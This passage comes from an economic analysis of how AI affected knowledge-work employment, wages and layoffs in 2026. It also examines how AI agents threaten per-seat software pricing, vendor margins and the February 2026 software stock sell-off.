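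AI was already in use in the comparison years of 2023, 2024 and 2025, so if it had been making things gradually worse, those summers would already include part of the effect. The survey also interviews few people in any one age group and occupation, so it could easily miss a modest increase in unemployment. The survey is much better evidence against the sudden rise in graduate unemployment that some business leaders predicted for 2026. Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock, had feared the highest rate in years.

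Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations suited to remote work. Many of those occupations are also exposed to AI, but employers may be reluctant to hire beginners who won't be trained in person. A study by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, summarised by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, found that remote work could explain the decline in junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' results from ADP data hardly change when they control for remote work, so results from the two data sets conflict.

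### Pay

Edlich and Slok (2026) conclude in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* that employers are responding to AI by holding down pay instead of cutting jobs. The two, who work for the investment firm Apollo Global Management, used data on 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 to compare those in which people use Claude heavily with the rest, before and after 2023. They report a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth in the heavily exposed occupations and no detectable change in employment.

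Edlich and Slok's figure of 6.7 per cent slower pay growth seems to mean that pay is 6.7 per cent lower than it would have been, although it could also mean that pay grew by, say, 2.8 per cent a year instead of 3. The first reading fits their estimate that 5.8 million workers are losing $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each, which is 6.7 per cent of a $72,000 salary. That would be a large effect for such a short period.

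Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost the reverse, with fewer jobs for young people and little difference in pay. The two employment results can both be true because Edlich and Slok combine workers of all ages. If 7.4 per cent of an occupation's workers are 22 to 25 and their number falls by 19 per cent, that alone reduces the occupation's total employment by only 1.4 per cent, which would be hard to detect.

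The disagreement about pay is harder to explain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can follow the same employee from month to month, while Edlich and Slok compare whole occupations. The studies also measure exposure differently. For their pay comparison, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used ratings of what AI could do, and Edlich and Slok used records of what people do with Claude. That difference alone can't account for the employment results, since young workers at ADP's clients also fared worst in occupations where AI is heavily used, but it might affect the pay results.

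Edlich and Slok's results also show a pattern that would be strange if AI were the cause. They find a 24.3 per cent decline for service workers, a 10.7 per cent decline for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, and no significant effect for top earners. Employers had raised pay quickly for restaurant and warehouse staff during the labour shortage after the pandemic. Low-paid workers in exposed jobs may seem to have done badly mainly because Edlich and Slok compare them with people whose pay rose so fast. I find the ADP result more believable, and the Danish study, which also uses payroll records, found no effect on wages either.

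Neither payroll study is conclusive about the best-paid knowledge workers. ADP's base-pay figures exclude bonuses and shares, which make up a good part of what a banker or senior programmer earns. A firm can cut those in a bad year without cutting salaries. Pay may also respond late, because employers dislike cutting wages and can wait for inflation to reduce their real value.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

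Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026 that companies attributed to AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, and the total equals 0.4 per cent of the 52 million American knowledge workers counted earlier. The count includes only announced cuts, so it misses firms that stopped hiring or didn't replace people who left. Most studies find that employers adjust in those ways, so the count may miss much of AI's effect on jobs.

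It also includes layoffs that may have little to do with AI. Blaming AI makes a chief executive sound more modern than blaming poor sales or past mistakes. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, has called AI a convenient scapegoat, arguing that before December 2025 AI wasn't good enough to do the jobs companies were cutting.

It is hard to tell whether AI caused the job cuts at Block, the payments company that owns Square and Cash App. In February 2026 its head, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that Block would cut more than 4,000 jobs, nearly half its staff, because AI tools allowed much smaller teams to do the work. Block's gross profit was growing, so weak sales are a poor explanation. But Block had roughly tripled its staff between 2019 and 2022, so it may have had more people than it needed even without AI. The evidence that AI displaced workers would be stronger if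 Block kept growing for several years without rehiring or outsourcing the work.

Monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI vary too much to be a good measure of its progress. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find work, recorded 38,579 such cuts in May 2026, about 40 per cent of the cuts employers announced that month. In October it recorded 1,265, a drop of 97 per cent. A few large announcements can produce a record month, and the reason executives prefer to give for cuts can change.

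Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said in April that the money for jobs is going to AI, whether or not AI is replacing the jobs themselves. If a company dismisses 1,000 people to pay for a data centre, AI is in a sense the reason, but it has not taken over their tasks. Part of the wage bill has still gone to AI suppliers, as the takeover view predicts, though the company may have to hire again if the work needs doing.

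Goldman Sachs also estimates AI's effect from employment data rather than company statements. As of June, it put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries. At that rate, AI would reduce American employment by less than 0.1 per cent a year. The bank says the losses are in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) mentions a later memo in which Goldman also found effects in finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

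People who lose a job exposed to AI take about five weeks longer to find another than other displaced workers do, and those aged 35 and over do worst, as Lichtenberg reported in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026). For a financial analyst on the average salary, five weeks' pay is about $11,200. So although experienced workers have mostly kept their jobs, they have more to lose if they are laid off. Delays like this make displacement costly in Falk and Tsoukalas's model.

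### Whether demand has weakened

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate, which Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). Consumer spending and business investment in AI both contributed to the upward revision. At the end of 2026, the economy does not show the weak sales, lower output and higher unemployment that layoffs should eventually cause on the shrinking-demand view.

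The US job market is weaker. Unemployment was only 4.0 per cent in November, but employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected them to add 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). It was the third monthly decline of the year, after February and July (Brown, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026).

Unemployment fell in November partly because people left the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 in the month and 1 million over the year. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, quotes one economist who calls the report "awesomely strong", arguing that nearly everybody who wants a job has one. If so, employers are short of workers, not customers. But displaced accountants who give up looking for work also leave the labour force, and they and people who retire by choice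 are both left out of the unemployment rate.

Hourly pay rose by 3 per cent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 per cent, so the average hour of work now buys about 0.7 per cent less. That could weaken demand, but a general shortage of customers would be unlikely to cause high inflation, because firms that can't sell their goods usually have to cut prices.

A shortage of customers would also hurt profits. Falk and Tsoukalas suggested looking for firms that lay off large numbers of people while their profits fall. Across the economy as a whole, profits rose by 9 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026), but this total could hide industries that fit Falk and Tsoukalas's description.

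The fall in labour's share of income is the figure that most resembles the shrinking-demand story. Employees received 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure for businesses fell from 53.7 per cent in the first quarter to 52.8 per cent in the second. Crosby puts the same measure at 63.9 per cent in early 2000, so it had been falling by about 0.4 points a year. The second-quarter fall of 0.9 points equals more than two years of decline at that rate.

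One quarter is too short to show a new trend, and most of the decline in labour's share happened well before generative AI. AI could still have contributed to the latest drop without replacing anybody, because heavy spending on chips raises chip makers' profits much faster than their payrolls, which lowers labour's share.

That spending is also a large part of why demand has held up. According to Goldman figures reported by Lichtenberg, investment in AI hardware is $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, or 2.1 per cent of GDP. In the example economy described earlier, moving $10 from wages to profits left a gap of $4 for investment to fill. At that ratio, extra investment of 2.1 per cent of GDP could offset a drop of about five points in the labour share. The real offset is probably smaller, because many of the chips are imported, and paying for them creates income abroad.

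The boom has also created jobs. Construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 above its normal trend, 1.5 times the number of layoffs attributed to AI. The comparison is loose because the first figure is an estimate relative to a trend and the second is a count of announced layoffs. The construction jobs also end when the building is finished, and they go to different people, since a laid-off graphic designer is unlikely to become an electrician in Louisiana.

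Productivity figures give a rough check on how much work AI has taken over. If firms were producing the same output with far fewer people, output per hour would be rising unusually fast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that it rose 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter, a rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no break in total factor productivity either. Firms may be paying for AI that they have not yet learned to use well. In a survey of about 7,000 French firms, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 67 per cent used generative AI at the start of 2026, but only 31 per cent of those firms had seen productivity gains.

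Those French firms expect further gains and moderate job losses over the next three years, but no significant fall in the prices they charge. If they are right, most of the savings will go to owners and AI suppliers, though firms may be underestimating how much competitors will force them to cut prices.

### How much spending comes from high earners

Replacing knowledge workers would hurt demand more if they account for a large share of consumer spending. Moody's Analytics, a research firm, estimated that the richest tenth of American households accounted for just under half of consumer spending in 2025, close to the figure in the Citrini scenario. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' household spending survey implies only about a quarter. The survey probably misses a lot of what rich people buy, while Moody's has to infer spending from data on income and wealth, so the true share is likely between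 the two.

Even the higher figure would not mean that half of spending depends on office salaries, because the richest tenth includes business owners, doctors and retired people living on investments. Many of them would gain from AI that raised profits and share prices. Most of the 52 million knowledge workers, including nearly 18 million in office support, are not in the richest tenth.

A more useful estimate starts from wages. If knowledge workers spend 60 cents of each dollar of their $4.93 trillion in pay, as the analysts in the opening example assumed, they spend about $3 trillion of it a year. That is around 14 per cent of consumer spending, which is roughly two-thirds of GDP, or about $22 trillion. If a tenth of those wages disappeared and nobody spent the money saved on pay, consumer spending would fall by about 1.4 per cent. That is a serious loss, but much smaller than one might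 infer from high earners' share of spending.

The national data could miss hundreds of thousands of knowledge jobs lost to AI. If AI had put 500,000 knowledge workers out of work, the same arithmetic puts their lost spending at about $28 billion a year, less than 0.1 per cent of GDP. If all of them were still looking for jobs, the unemployment rate would be about 0.3 percentage points higher, and it often moves that much within a year for other reasons. Five million people out of work would add about 3 points. That rise would be obvious in the data, so mass displacement is very unlikely to have happened so far.

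The current low rate of layoffs may also be misleading, because companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. Goldman Sachs reached that finding and expects AI eventually to displace about one worker in 11, according to Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026). The bank expects little hiring and little firing for another year, according to his *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*. The history of layoffs in downturns supports the part of the shrinking-demand argument in which weak sales lead firms to automate. If companies behave the same way again, AI could deepen the next recession even if it does not cause it.

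## Why software revenue depends on the number of workers

When the firm in the opening example replaced ten analysts, it also cancelled ten software licences, and the software company lost $30,000 a year. The software company charged for each analyst with a login, so its revenue fell with its customer's headcount even though its product worked as well as before. Investors and industry analysts disagree about how much such companies would lose if AI replaced knowledge workers on a large scale, because a company that sells tools to accountants could also sell the AI agents that replace them.

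### How per-seat pricing works

Under per-seat pricing, the monthly charge is the same whether an employee uses the program all day or never opens it. A vendor might start with 50 seats in one department and add more as other departments join and the customer hires. Activant's *Software is Dead?!* (2026) describes this growth in seats as a key part of software companies' success over most of the past two decades. Customers accepted per-seat pricing because the number of users was a reasonable guide to a program's value and the bill was easy to predict. It was very profitable for vendors because an extra user cost almost nothing to serve and the customer's own hiring produced the sale.

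Investors track this growth through net revenue retention, which is what last year's customers spend this year as a percentage of what they spent last year. If a customer goes from 1,000 seats to 1,100 and the price rises by 3 per cent, the figure is 113 per cent. According to Bain's *Why SaaS Stocks Have Dropped* (2026), net revenue retention had stalled across the industry by early 2026, partly because seat growth was contributing less. Gross retention, which ignores any increase in spending, still averaged about 90 per cent or better, so few customers were leaving.

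A vendor can miss out on the benefits of AI even if its customers keep all their staff. GitLab sells tools that programmers use to store, test and release code. Activant reports that releases per user have risen by 35 to 45 per cent as coding agents have spread, yet GitLab's revenue growth fell to its slowest since it went public, because it charges per user rather than per release. Activant thinks this is a more immediate problem for vendors than losing paid users.

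### A customer that cuts 30 per cent of its users

Suppose a customer pays $100 a month for each of 1,000 seats, or $1.2 million a year. If it cuts 30 per cent of its users, it pays for 700 seats, and the vendor loses $360,000 a year. To recover that from the remaining seats, the vendor has to raise the monthly price to about $143, an increase of 43 per cent. In general, if the customer cuts a share x of its users, the price has to rise by a fraction x/(1 − x).

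| Users cut | Revenue lost per year | Price rise needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $120,000 | 11% |
| 30% | $360,000 | 43% |
| 50% | $600,000 | 100% |
| 70% | $840,000 | 233% |

Bain gives the example of a customer that buys 450 seats instead of 500 and lets an agent do the rest of the work. The vendor could probably make up for that 10 per cent cut by raising its price about 11 per cent. A 30 per cent cut would require an increase of about 43 per cent. SaaStr's *Gartner*, a post about the research firm's forecast that software spending will grow 15.2 per cent in 2026, implies that price rises account for about nine points of that growth. At 9 per cent a year, a 43 per cent increase would take just over four years, and the vendor was presumably counting on those price rises already.

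The customer could afford the higher price of $143 a seat. Its software bill would be the same as before, and it would save $24 million a year by dismissing 300 people who earned $80,000 each. But customers that kept all their staff would pay 43 per cent more for the same product, and some of them would leave. The vendor has some time to prepare. In CRN Australia's *Agentic ‘Saaspocalypse’ to rewrite software buying rules*, Kathryn Giudes, who chairs a software company, says that customers still sign for licences, seats and annual terms. A customer that dismisses people in February may therefore keep paying for their seats until December.

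The vendor could also recover the $30,000 a month by selling AI. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists an AI add-on at $125 per user a month, and at that price 240 of the 700 remaining users would have to buy it. If the vendor instead charged 10 cents for each action an agent performs, as Salesforce also does, the agent would have to perform 300,000 actions a month. At Intercom's price of 99 cents for each resolved query, it would have to resolve about 30,300 queries a month.

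That is not many if the 300 people used to answer customers. At six queries an hour, each would have handled about 960 a month, for a total of 288,000. An agent that resolved just over a tenth of these at 99 cents each would replace all the lost revenue. If it resolved all of them, the vendor would collect about $285,000 a month, more than nine times what the 300 seats brought in. So a vendor can gain from the replacement of its own users, provided that the customer buys the agent from that vendor and both sides can count the work. A financial analyst's forecast is much harder to price this way than a customer query, which is unusually easy to count.

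### Four threats to software vendors

Software vendors could lose users as AI displaces workers, as in the example, but so far this is mostly a forecast. Activant reported in May 2026 that Salesforce's seats were still growing and that ServiceNow, whose software handles requests to IT departments, had 25 per cent user growth at the end of 2025. It expects any decline to take much longer than investors fear, and cites a Danish study that found no effect on hours or hiring two years after ChatGPT's release. In the later Danish comparison, however, small firms that adopted AI ended up about 15 per cent below their expected employment. Employers mostly respond to AI by hiring less, so vendors would see seat growth slow before the number of seats fell.

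AI agents can also reduce the number of seats a company needs, even if it keeps every employee. Suppose 50 salespeople stop opening their customer database and ask an AI assistant to update it for them. The assistant works through an application programming interface, a connection that lets one program operate another, so the company may need only a handful of logins. IDC's *Agent Supplier or Featureware* (2026) points out that the vendor then also loses much of what justified its price, such as a familiar interface and a well-known brand, because users no longer see them.

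A program that nobody sees is easier to replace. Activant gives the example of Splunk, which stores and searches companies' security logs. Some customers now filter their logs and keep most of them in cheap cloud storage, where other tools can search them. A log entry is easy to move because it stands alone, whereas a record of a sale comes with a history, approvals and rules about who may change it.

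Customers might also use AI to write their own software. A firm that pays $50,000 a year for a planning tool might try to build something similar with a $20-a-month Claude subscription. Activant thinks large companies won't, because maintenance makes up more than 60 per cent of software's lifetime cost and they would have to keep the program secure themselves. The first reason is getting weaker, since agents that can finish a week's programming can also do a lot of maintenance. But a vendor can spread the cost of maintenance over thousands of customers, and companies still want someone else to be accountable for errors in software such as payroll. Even AI developers advertise for staff who know Salesforce and Slack, which suggests that they haven't written their own replacements.

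The heads of IT IDC interviewed were not considering building their own accounting or personnel systems. They might build smaller programs, such as ones to plan deliveries or review pay, where each company's needs differ and the law is simple. Companies that sell only such programs are at greater risk than Salesforce.

Finally, AI developers sell to the same customers. In January 2026 Anthropic released plugins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office workers. CIO (2026) describes them as aimed at specific business roles. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer connectors to programs such as Microsoft 365, Notion and Jira, so people can use them from within Claude or ChatGPT. Activant compares this with Microsoft's position in the 1990s. Windows came with Internet Explorer, and Netscape, the leading browser, lost its market in about eighteen months because people used the browser they already had.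 If people reached their other software through an AI developer's product, the developer could favour one customer database over another, learn which database features agents use, and eventually build its own database.

*AI软件股冰火两重天，华尔街担忧SaaS被颠覆* (刘, 2026) notes that many software companies also buy their AI from these competitors. A vendor can't easily undercut a rival that sets the price of the vendor's main input. Intercom, now renamed Fin after its agent, avoids some of this dependence by running the agent on its own model, Apex.

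Start-ups also compete with established vendors, usually without copying their products. Activant looked at American and European start-ups that raised more than $1 million in early funding in 2025, and judged that only 27 per cent were competing directly with an established software company. Among those expanding the market, the most common aim was to automate labour. If a start-up's agent resolves half of employees' computer problems before anybody files a request, ServiceNow's system for tracking requests becomes less valuable, even though nobody has replaced it.

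### What vendors have in their favour

An agent that pays suppliers needs information on which invoices are genuine, who may approve them and where to record the payment. Much of this is already in the customer's accounting software, but a copy of the ledger doesn't give the agent authority to act on it. IDC argues that software vendors can provide agents with correct data, enforce permissions and keep an audit trail (a record of who did what and when), even when another company built the agent.

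Switching is also expensive. A company that changes its accounting system has to move years of records and reconnect every program that used the old one, and a mistake could leave its staff unpaid. EY calls customers' reluctance to switch an "inertia moat". Forrester's *SaaS As We Know It Is Dead* lists vendors' industry experience and networks of consultants as further advantages, but warns that even vendors that put AI first could end up with another company's AI agents between them and their customers. Customers told Bain that they would prefer to buy AI from their existing vendors, but at the start of 2026 most of those vendors had yet to offer them anything compelling.

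IDC's survey of organisations with at least 500 employees found a similar preference. In April 2026, 74 per cent had deployed at least one agent, and the kinds that software vendors supply were the most numerous and the fastest growing. IDC counted agents rather than spending, so ten trivial agents inside an existing program would count for more than one that ran a whole department. The word "agent" is also often used as a marketing label. George Brocklehurst, an analyst at Gartner, estimates that about 70 per cent of the agents on sale are "agent-washing", Channel Dive reports.

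Agents may use software far more than people do. A salesperson might look up 20 customers in a day, while an agent could check all 5,000 every night. Ontargetish's *Salesforce bill up 83%, Notion usage dead* describes what happened at SaaStr, a media company for software founders that now has three employees and more than 20 agents. SaaStr cut its Salesforce seats for people from more than ten to two, plus one for agents, yet its annual bill rose from $12,000 to $22,000. It also stopped using Notion, a program for shared notes and documents. This is one very small and very enthusiastic company, but the contrast makes sense because agents need the customer records, while three employees have little need for a program to share notes.

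These defences may be stronger when a customer uses many agents. Activant argues that if 20 specialised agents rely on the same customer records, the company that keeps those records becomes harder to remove. If a single assistant does everything, the database is one of several that the assistant could use.

Vendors could also sell software for work that has never had any. Employees spend a lot of time moving information between programs, for instance by checking a budget in one system and stock in a spreadsheet before answering a supplier. Bain (2026) estimates that automating such work could be worth $100 billion in the United States, of which vendors have captured $4–6 billion. The $100 billion is about 2 per cent of the American wage bill for knowledge work, a much more cautious estimate than the venture capital firms'. But the work spans programs from different vendors, so none of them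 has an obvious advantage over a start-up.

### Charging by use, by task or by result

A vendor whose customers rely on agents needs to charge for something other than the number of employees. It can charge for the computing that customers use. In June 2026, GitHub, which hosts programmers' code, began charging for AI by the token, the small piece of text that a model reads or writes (CIO Dive, 2026). A vendor can instead set a price for each task, however much computing it takes. Salesforce first charged $2 per conversation with its agent, and in May 2025 it added a price of 10 cents per action (Salesforce, 2025). A vendor can also charge only for results, as Intercom has done since 2023.

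The table gives list prices from Salesforce and Fin's *Get the #1 AI Agent*.

| What the customer pays for | Product | List price |
|---|---|---|
| Seat | Salesforce AI add-on, unlimited use by employees | $125 a month |
| Seat | Fin's customer service software | from $29 a month |
| Task | Salesforce agent, one action | $0.10 |
| Task | Salesforce agent, one action in a phone call | $0.15 |
| Task | Salesforce agent, one conversation | $2.00 |
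| Result | Fin, one query resolved | $0.99 |
| Result | Fin, one promising sales lead identified | $9.99 |
| Result | Salesforce Help Agent, one query resolved | $2.00 |

The choice makes a large difference to the bill. When a shopper asks where an order is, Salesforce's agent takes two actions, one to identify the shopper and one to look up the order, which cost 20 cents in total. The same exchange would cost $2 at Salesforce's per-conversation price, or 99 cents from Fin if it counts as resolved. Salesforce's per-conversation price is cheaper than its per-action price only when a conversation needs more than 20 actions.

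The pricing method also determines who pays when the agent fails. If it takes ten actions over each query and resolves half of them, a customer paying by the action spends $2 for every query resolved. If the customer pays by result, the vendor bears the cost of failures. The vendor then has a good reason to improve the agent, but also a reason to define success generously. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes a charge that applied only when the person asking confirmed that the answer had worked. Fin now also charges for people who go quiet for 24 hours, so somebody who gave up in frustration could count as a success, according to Abbas (2026), in *How Much Does Intercom Fin Cost in 2026?*

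Buyers favour paying by use or result more often in surveys than in the contracts they sign. Futurum's *The Pricing Split* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of enterprise buyers prefer these methods, though it disputes that agents are eliminating seats. Giudes told CRN Australia that purchasing departments cannot yet compare offers priced by result, so they choose offers they can compare. Vendors also have reasons to keep seats. SaaStr was still paying for Notion months after its staff stopped opening it, and under pricing by use Notion would have lost that revenue at once.

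Established vendors are preparing for both outcomes. Salesforce, which grew by selling seats, still sells seats with unlimited AI for employees, but it charges per action or conversation for agents that deal with the public. It also agreed in June 2026 to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026).

### Why margins may fall

An extra user of ordinary software costs the vendor almost nothing, but an agent uses computing every time it works. Suppose a vendor charges a price P for each query resolved, each attempt costs c in computing, and the agent succeeds with probability p. The vendor pays for 1/p attempts to earn one payment, so its margin is

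1 − c/(pP).

The table shows the margin when the price is 99 cents and each attempt costs 30 cents.

| Success rate | Computing cost per paid result | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $0.33 | 66% |
| 70% | $0.43 | 57% |
| 50% | $0.60 | 39% |
| 30% | $1.00 | −1% |

At the same price, a vendor can make a good profit on a customer with simple queries and tidy records and nothing on a customer with neither. BCG's *Rethinking B2B Software Pricing in the Era of AI* (2025) mentions a seller of customer engagement software whose margins differed by more than 70 percentage points between customers. In the table, the success rate alone produces a range of 67 points.

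Unlimited use for a fixed price is risky for a similar reason. If each action costs the vendor 2 cents in computing, an employee who uses 500 actions a month costs the vendor $10. An employee who leaves an agent running overnight and uses 10,000 costs it $200, more than the $125 it earns from the add-on. Heavy users like this are probably one reason GitHub switched to charging by the token.

Some of this pressure is already visible at Snowflake, a data storage company that charges by use. The gross margin on its products (what remains of revenue after the direct cost of providing them) fell from 76 to 72.6 per cent in a year, and the company blamed AI work for part of the fall, 刘 reports. He also cites BCG's advice that software companies accept margins of 50 to 60 per cent on new AI products at first. Products that depend on the leading models may never reach the 80 to 90 per cent that software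 companies are used to.

With margins like these, a vendor that replaces all its lost seat revenue with AI revenue still earns less gross profit. If the vendor in the earlier example had a gross margin of 80 per cent on seats, losing $360,000 of seat revenue cost it $288,000 in gross profit. At a margin of 55 per cent on AI, it would have to sell about $524,000 of AI to make up that loss.

A vendor can earn more from a much larger sale even at a lower margin. A customer service representative's $100 seat earned the vendor $80 a month. If an agent attempts the same person's 960 queries and resolves 70 per cent of them, the vendor collects about $665 at 99 cents per resolved query, pays $288 for computing and keeps $377. But if a competitor forces the price down to 50 cents, the vendor keeps only $48, less than it earned from the seat. Cheaper AI models would raise its profit until competitors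 used them to cut prices again.

### Gartner's estimate of spending at risk

In July 2026 Gartner (2026) estimated that up to $234 billion of spending on business applications was exposed to "agentic arbitrage" between then and 2030. That would be about 20 per cent of spending on business application subscriptions by 2030. Gartner's term refers to agents completing tasks across several systems, so that people need to use each system's own screens less. The estimate therefore mainly concerns agents that bypass vendors' screens, and only indirectly the loss of users to layoffs.

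Gartner has not published the calculation. The same figure appeared in its webinar *SaaSpocalypse* (2026), recorded in March, so it doesn't reflect anything that happened in the spring or summer. Gartner also doesn't say whether the $234 billion is for 2030 alone or for all the years up to then. If it is for 2030 alone, the whole market would be about $1.17 trillion that year, compared with the $1.43 trillion that Gartner (2026) expected the world to spend on all software in 2026. If it is a total, it comes to about $50 billion a year. The 20 per cent is therefore easier to interpret than the dollar amount.

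Gartner expects new companies to take some of the spending at risk, and established vendors to keep some by selling agents that replace their own older products. Its broader forecast is more favorable to established vendors. Agents that work across different vendors' software bring in $78.1 billion in 2030, against $1 trillion for agents built into business software, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner's $5.95 trillion AI forecast* (2026). The $78.1 billion may understate what established vendors lose, because an agent that costs $1 could let a customer cancel $3 of seats.

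These forecasts also change quickly. In August 2025, Gartner (2025) forecast that, in the best case, agents could bring in just over $450 billion of business application revenue by 2035. Less than a year later, its forecast for 2030 was more than twice that amount, although Gartner had changed its categories.

Channel Dive reports that Brocklehurst expects software spending to keep growing by roughly 12 per cent through 2030. If he means 12 per cent a year, spending in 2030 would be 57 per cent higher than in 2026. Even if a fifth of that 2030 spending disappeared, the total would still be about 26 per cent higher than in 2026.

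## What has happened to software firms and outsourcers in 2026

If AI had already displaced many knowledge workers, companies that charge per worker should be losing revenue. Investors sold software shares early in 2026 partly because they expected such a decline, and by April an index of large American software companies had lost about a quarter of its value. By October the index had recovered, and the biggest vendors were still growing. Their results don't yet show whether displacement will reduce their revenue, because AI has probably displaced too few people so far to have a visible effect.

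### The sell-off in February

Anthropic released 11 plugins for Claude Cowork on 30 January, Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026) reported. A plugin combines instructions, commands and connections to other programs so that Claude can do a particular job, such as sales or finance. Anthropic gave the plugins away. The legal plugin reviews documents, flags risks and tracks compliance, according to Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins*. Anthropic told users to have a licensed attorney review everything it produced.

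Lawyers could already buy similar tools from start-ups such as Harvey and Legora, but this one worried investors because it came from the developer of the underlying model. Reinicke, Easton and Ren point out in *Anthropic AI tool sparks selloff from software to broader market* that Legora relies on models from companies like Anthropic, while Anthropic can adapt its own. Jackson Ader, an analyst at the bank KeyBanc, thought tools for sales, marketing or finance might follow.

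The following Tuesday, shares in companies that sell information to lawyers fell the most. The table shows some of the falls reported in Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026).

| Company | Main business | Fall on 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| LegalZoom | Online legal services | 19.7% |
| Thomson Reuters | Legal database, news | nearly 18% |
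| RELX | Legal and professional information | 14% |
| Wolters Kluwer | Legal and professional information | about 13% |
| Omnicom | Advertising | 11.2% |
| FactSet | Financial data | 10.5% |
| Morningstar | Investment research | 9% |

On Wednesday an index of Indian software exporters fell 6 per cent, its worst day in nearly six years (The Star, *US software stocks stabilize after bruising selloff on AI disruption fears*, 2026). On Thursday Anthropic released a version of Claude for financial analysis, and financial companies' shares fell too (Semafor, *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work*, 2026). An investment fund that tracks software shares lost 12 per cent in four days before buyers returned on Friday (Bloomberg, 2026).

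Shares in firms that lend to software companies or own them also fell, with KKR, Ares and TPG each down more than 10 per cent at one point on the Tuesday. *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI’s path* (Ford and Reinicke, 2026) adds that more than $17.7 billion of loans to American technology companies dropped to distressed prices over four weeks, which suggests lenders feared defaults. Citrini Research published its scenario later that month, so its warning about private credit described a fear investors already had.

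### Why the published losses range from $285 billion to $2 trillion

Published totals for software companies' stock-market losses cover different companies and periods. The largest, $2 trillion, comes from JPMorgan analysts, who measured losses since the companies' peak within the previous 12 months. Edwards (2026), in *Why that $2 trillion software stock wipeout didn’t derail the AI bull*, quotes them correctly but also wrongly describes the $2 trillion as one week's loss. *The $1.6 Trillion Meltdown That Swept Through Software Stocks* counts from the start of the year, and Singh and Ahmed count from 28 January.

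| Loss | Period | Companies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $285 billion | 3 February | Software, financial services and asset management | Reinicke and colleagues |
| $611 billion | 2–6 February | 164 companies in the same sectors | Bloomberg |
| Over $800 billion | Six trading days to 4 February | S&P 500 software and services index | The Star |
| Almost $1 trillion | Seven days to about 4 February | An iShares software fund | Ford and Reinicke |
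| About $1 trillion | 28 January to 5 February | S&P 500 software and services index | Singh and Ahmed |
| $1.6 trillion | January to about the start of March | A State Street software fund | *The $1.6 Trillion Meltdown That Swept Through Software Stocks* |
| About $2 trillion | From the peak to early February | Software companies | JPMorgan, in Edwards |

Fortune (2026) put the loss in technology shares at $300 billion in a single session, close to the lowest figure in the table.

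The one-day and one-week totals are the best guides to the effect of Anthropic's releases. The trillion-dollar totals include the $357 billion that Microsoft lost on one day in late January, after its cloud business slowed and investors worried about its AI spending. More than a third of the S&P index's loss seems to come from that one day, before the plugins existed. ServiceNow and the German company SAP also fell sharply that month after disappointing results. The iShares fund had already lost 15 per cent in January, so Anthropic's plugins sped up a fall that had already begun.

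Investors also had different fears. Jonathan McMullan, an analyst at the investment firm Schroders, told Reuters that AI lets businesses do more with fewer staff, which threatens per-user pricing. Analysts at Morgan Stanley worried that specialised legal tools would compete with Thomson Reuters. Jose (2026), in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*, attributes the sell-off to fears that companies would use AI to write their own programs. Only the first of these fears depends on customers employing fewer people.

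### Share prices and expected growth

Profit forecasts for software companies rose while their shares fell. In early February, analysts expected software companies in the S&P 500 to earn 19 per cent more in 2026 than in 2025, up from a forecast of 16 per cent a few months earlier. Yet Salesforce's shares cost 14 times its expected annual profit, compared with an average of 46 times over the past decade, according to Bloomberg.

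A simple formula shows how a share can lose so much value while profits rise. Suppose a company pays all its profit to shareholders, the profit grows at a rate g for ever, and investors want a return of r a year. Then

price ÷ annual profit = 1/(r − g).

If investors want a return of 9 per cent a year, a price of 46 times profit implies growth of about 6.8 per cent a year, and a price of 14 times implies about 1.9 per cent. Lowering expected growth from the first rate to the second would cut the value of the shares by 70 per cent, even with current profit unchanged. The formula is crude, and the average of 46 includes years when interest rates were close to zero, which raised the prices of growing companies. But it explains why investors could sell Salesforce before it had lost any customers to AI. As Ford and Reinicke noted, in February neither Salesforce nor ServiceNow had told investors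 that AI was costing them customers.

Jose reports that the S&P 500 software and services index fell by more than 26 per cent between late January and its lowest point in April. Undoing a fall of that size takes a rise of about 35 per cent. The recovery began in late June, and by 6 October the index was 5 per cent above its level at the start of the year. Ehsan (2026) found in *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* that one software fund had risen 41 per cent since April.

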